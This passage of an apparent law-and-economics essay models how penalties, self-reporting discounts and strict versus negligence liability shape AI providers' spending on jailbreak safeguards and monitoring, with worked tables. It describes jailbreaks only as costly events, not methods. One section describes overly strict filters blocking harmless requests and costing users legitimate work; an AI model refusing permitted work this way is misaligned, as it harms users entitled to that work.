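With a halved penalty, the provider wastes $1 million on the checklist but still buys the safeguards that matter. On these figures, it would do so as long as the reduced penalty was more than $8 million. Regulators could therefore forgive most, but not all, of a $50 million penalty without removing the incentive to buy those safeguards.

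Full protection would be safer if the checklist were harder to pass. If a provider's safeguards had to withstand an independent attack, and only the $2 million version could, the safe harbor would work much like a well-set negligence standard. The reduced penalty is useful mainly because lawmakers may not know whether their chosen precautions work.

### When would a provider report itself?

Officials could catch more bypasses if providers reported them. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, work out when it pays to do so. Let *r* be the penalty after a report, *s* the penalty if officials discover an unreported violation, and *p* the chance that they discover it. Someone who cares only about the penalty reports if:

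*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

If reporting halves the penalty, a provider gains by reporting when its chance of being caught exceeds one half. A surcharge for concealment lowers that threshold, because staying silent becomes more expensive. For a $50 million violation:

| Penalty if reported | Penalty if concealed and discovered | Chance of discovery above which reporting is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $50 million | 50% |
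| $25 million | $75 million | 33% |
| $25 million | $100 million | 25% |
| $5 million | $50 million | 10% |

BIS's practice falls somewhere between the first row and the rows with surcharges, but it doesn't publish the size of its surcharge, so a provider can't calculate the threshold.

The last row shows how to get providers to report bypasses when officials would otherwise discover only one in ten. But a provider that expects to pay only $5 million after reporting a bypass would rather spend nothing on robustness. Officials could avoid this by raising the penalty for concealment instead of lowering the one for reporting. If a reported bypass cost $50 million and a concealed one $500 million, the provider would have reason to report and to spend $2 million on safeguards.

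Under Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, people who report themselves pay about what they would have expected to pay by keeping quiet, so the law deters them as much as before. The state saves money because it doesn't have to investigate them, but it still has to investigate enough of the others to make silence risky. Peters told Congress that his office's resources were "spread thin" and that the volume of violations was outpacing them. Companies that believe him have less reason to come forward.

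The threshold is higher if reporting is itself expensive. Suppose the fine would be $1 million, reporting halves it, and the lawyers' review costs $300,000. Reporting would then cost the provider $800,000, which is worthwhile only if its chance of being caught is above 80%. A possible shutdown also raises the threshold, because the discount doesn't cover it. If the fine is $50 million and officials who learn of the violation also order a shutdown costing $49 million one time in five, halving the fine moves the threshold from 50% to about 58%.

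The chance of discovery varies greatly between bypasses. A provider can be almost certain that officials will hear of a jailbreak if a researcher has already told a journalist about it, but the chance may be close to zero if the only evidence is in the provider's own logs. A discount alone therefore tends to elicit reports of bypasses that officials would probably have learned about anyway. To learn about the others, officials would need a large surcharge or some way to inspect the logs.

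Ramakrishnan suggests a similar surcharge for lawsuits. A developer that lost a case would pay extra damages, in one version if it had not disclosed the harm, and in the other if it had not taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose it. Either version could cover harm the developer never discovered, so neither would reward it for not looking. The second is fairer because the first would also punish a developer that had looked carefully and found nothing.

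### Why strict liability can discourage monitoring

A provider can report only the bypasses it discovers, and if it is strictly liable, it may prefer not to discover them. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) explains this preference in companies whose employees break the law, developing an argument from *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994). A provider has less control over its users than over its employees, but it can also monitor users, punish them and hand over evidence.

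Monitoring has two opposing effects on the penalties a company expects. It prevents some wrongdoing, which lowers them, but it also makes the authorities more likely to find out about the rest. Arlen and Kraakman give an example in which a company that doesn't monitor has five wrongs, each with a one in five chance of detection. If it monitors, there are only three wrongs, but the authorities detect each with a chance of one in two. If every detected wrong brings a fine *F*, the expected fines are:

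Without monitoring: 5 × 1/5 × *F* = *F*

With monitoring: 3 × 1/2 × *F* = 1.5*F*

Monitoring prevents two wrongs but raises the company's expected fines by half, and the company must also pay for the monitoring. A larger fine makes the problem worse. Arlen and Kraakman give the example of a securities firm that records its brokers' phone calls and so creates evidence against itself. An AI provider's conversation logs could also become evidence against it, since investigators can demand them.

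These numbers were chosen to make the point, and monitoring can pay for itself if it prevents enough wrongdoing. For example, if monitoring reduced the five wrongs to one, the expected fines would fall to half of *F*. Filters that stop a jailbreak immediately may well have this effect. The danger is greater for reviews of old conversations, which can reveal a violation but can't undo it.

A strictly liable company may also announce monitoring and then not carry it out. If people would commit three wrongs while believing they were monitored, actually monitoring them would cost the company 1.5*F* in expected fines, plus the expense of monitoring. Not monitoring them would cost only 0.6*F*, because the chance of detecting each wrong would stay at one in five. Employees who understand this will ignore the announcement, and an AI provider's users might too.

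One solution is to excuse a company from liability if it monitors properly. The company then has no reason to fear what it finds, and regulators can check its records afterward to confirm that it did the monitoring. But regulators have to know what proper monitoring is, and the company no longer pays for harm that occurs despite it. Another approach would bar the government from using a company's monitoring records against it, but Arlen and Kraakman doubt that companies would trust officials to ignore what the records showed.

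They prefer a mixture of strict liability and duties. Every company pays for violations, but one that fails to monitor, investigate and report pays much more. Suppose each of the wrongs in their example does $1 million of harm. One way to set the two penalties is to divide the harm by the chance of detection with and without monitoring:

| | Penalty per detected wrong | Expected penalties |
|---|---|---|
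| Company does not monitor | $1 million ÷ 1/5 = $5 million | 5 × 1/5 × $5 million = $5 million |
| Company monitors and reports | $1 million ÷ 1/2 = $2 million | 3 × 1/2 × $2 million = $3 million |

Monitoring saves the company $2 million in penalties, which equals the harm from the two wrongs it prevents, so the company will monitor if doing so costs less than $2 million. The difference between the penalties must also be large enough to make the company report what it finds. With penalties of $2 million and $5 million, Kaplow and Shavell's formula gives a threshold of 40%. If officials were less likely than that to discover a concealed violation, the higher penalty would have to rise.

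BIS's penalty guidelines have roughly this structure, although a company has to guess the amounts. Strict liability without credit for monitoring and disclosure would be worse, especially if the provider could easily delete its logs.

Arlen and Kraakman still favor strict liability for most preventive measures, such as screening new employees, because a company usually knows better than a court which measures are worth the money. The same reasoning applies to a provider choosing between refusal training and another classifier. Independent jailbreak tests somewhat reduce the provider's advantage, since they let a regulator compare how well different providers' safeguards perform without knowing how each one works.

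### Harm larger than the company's assets

Liability also gives a company less incentive to spend on robustness when the harm is greater than everything the company owns. Suppose the provider in the $50 million example is a startup with $6 million. If it spends nothing, it expects to lose 40% of $6 million, or $2.4 million. If it spends $2 million under strict liability, its expected loss falls to $600,000, but its total expected cost is $2.6 million, which is $200,000 more than if it spends nothing.

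Negligence does slightly better here. The startup escapes liability by spending $2 million, which saves it $400,000 compared with spending nothing. But if its assets were below $5 million, negligence would also fail to give it a financial reason to spend the money.

Ramakrishnan gives a larger example to show this advantage of negligence. A developer with $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe, and can choose among three packages of safeguards. The expected costs follow from those figures:

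| Safeguards | Chance of catastrophe | Cost to a strictly liable developer | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

A strictly liable developer would choose the basic package, although the comprehensive one is by far the best for society. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the stronger packages. This holds for the advanced package, because complying would cost $50 million instead of $60 million. But if a court required the comprehensive package, complying would cost $200 million, so the developer would still do better to buy the basic one and risk bankruptcy.

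A conduct rule could close that gap if the developer expected fines of more than $140 million a year for skipping the comprehensive package. Arlen and Kraakman similarly suggest checking a company's monitoring in advance if a penalty after the harm would come too late to matter.

One study found that 35.7% of organizations convicted of federal crimes between 1984 and 1990 couldn't afford to compensate for the harm they caused. Most convicted firms in that period were closely held, so the figure is weak evidence about a company like Google. But even the richest provider might be unable to pay for the harm from the worst cyberattack or biological weapon.

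The threat of bankruptcy can encourage risk-taking. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer facing a ruinous judgment might rush out a more dangerous model in the hope of earning enough to survive. If the gamble failed, the developer would lose little more than it already stood to lose.

### What the example leaves out

**Reputation.** Customers may leave a provider after a well-publicized bypass. If a serious bypass cost the provider $5 million in lost business as well as a $5 million penalty, the $2 million budget would become worthwhile. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the damage litigation does to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it pays. Negligence suits may do more of this damage than strict liability suits, because the victim has to investigate what the company did wrong. But customers, like a regulator applying strict liability, punish a provider for whatever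 comes to light, so market pressure alone doesn't produce enough monitoring, as Arlen and Kraakman point out.

**Over-blocking.** When a provider sets its robustness budget, it doesn't count the work its users lose when a filter blocks harmless requests. Suppose it can make its $2 million filter stricter at no extra cost, which cuts the chance of a serious bypass from 10% to 7% and prevents $1.5 million of expected harm. Users lose $3 million of legitimate work, but the provider loses only $500,000 in canceled subscriptions. Under strict liability, the provider would tighten the filter, leaving society $1.5 million worse off. Under negligence, it would have no reason to tighten the filter if it knew a court would accept the original setting. If it were unsure, it might tighten the filter anyway to be safe.

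Nobody can say how likely a serious bypass is at a given safeguard budget. If every chance in the original table were a tenth as large, spending nothing would be best, because $2 million of safeguards would prevent only $1.5 million of expected harm. Tests like FAR.AI's measure how easily an expert can jailbreak a model, but not how many criminals will try or how much damage they will do. Strict liability leaves estimating the risk to the provider, which usually has the best information. Under negligence, a court or regulator has to make its own estimate, probably after a bypass has made the danger look obvious.

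**Evidence from AI providers.** All of these calculations assume that a provider chooses the option with the lowest expected cost. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, although no US law made a jailbreak a violation in itself. It may have been protecting its reputation, anticipating regulation or trying to prevent harm for its own sake, and the calculations can't show which motives mattered. There is also little direct evidence of how providers' budgets respond to liability. Researchers could look for changes after the EU's new product liability rules take effect, but providers often sell the same model in Europe and the United States, so an unaffected comparison group will be hard to find.
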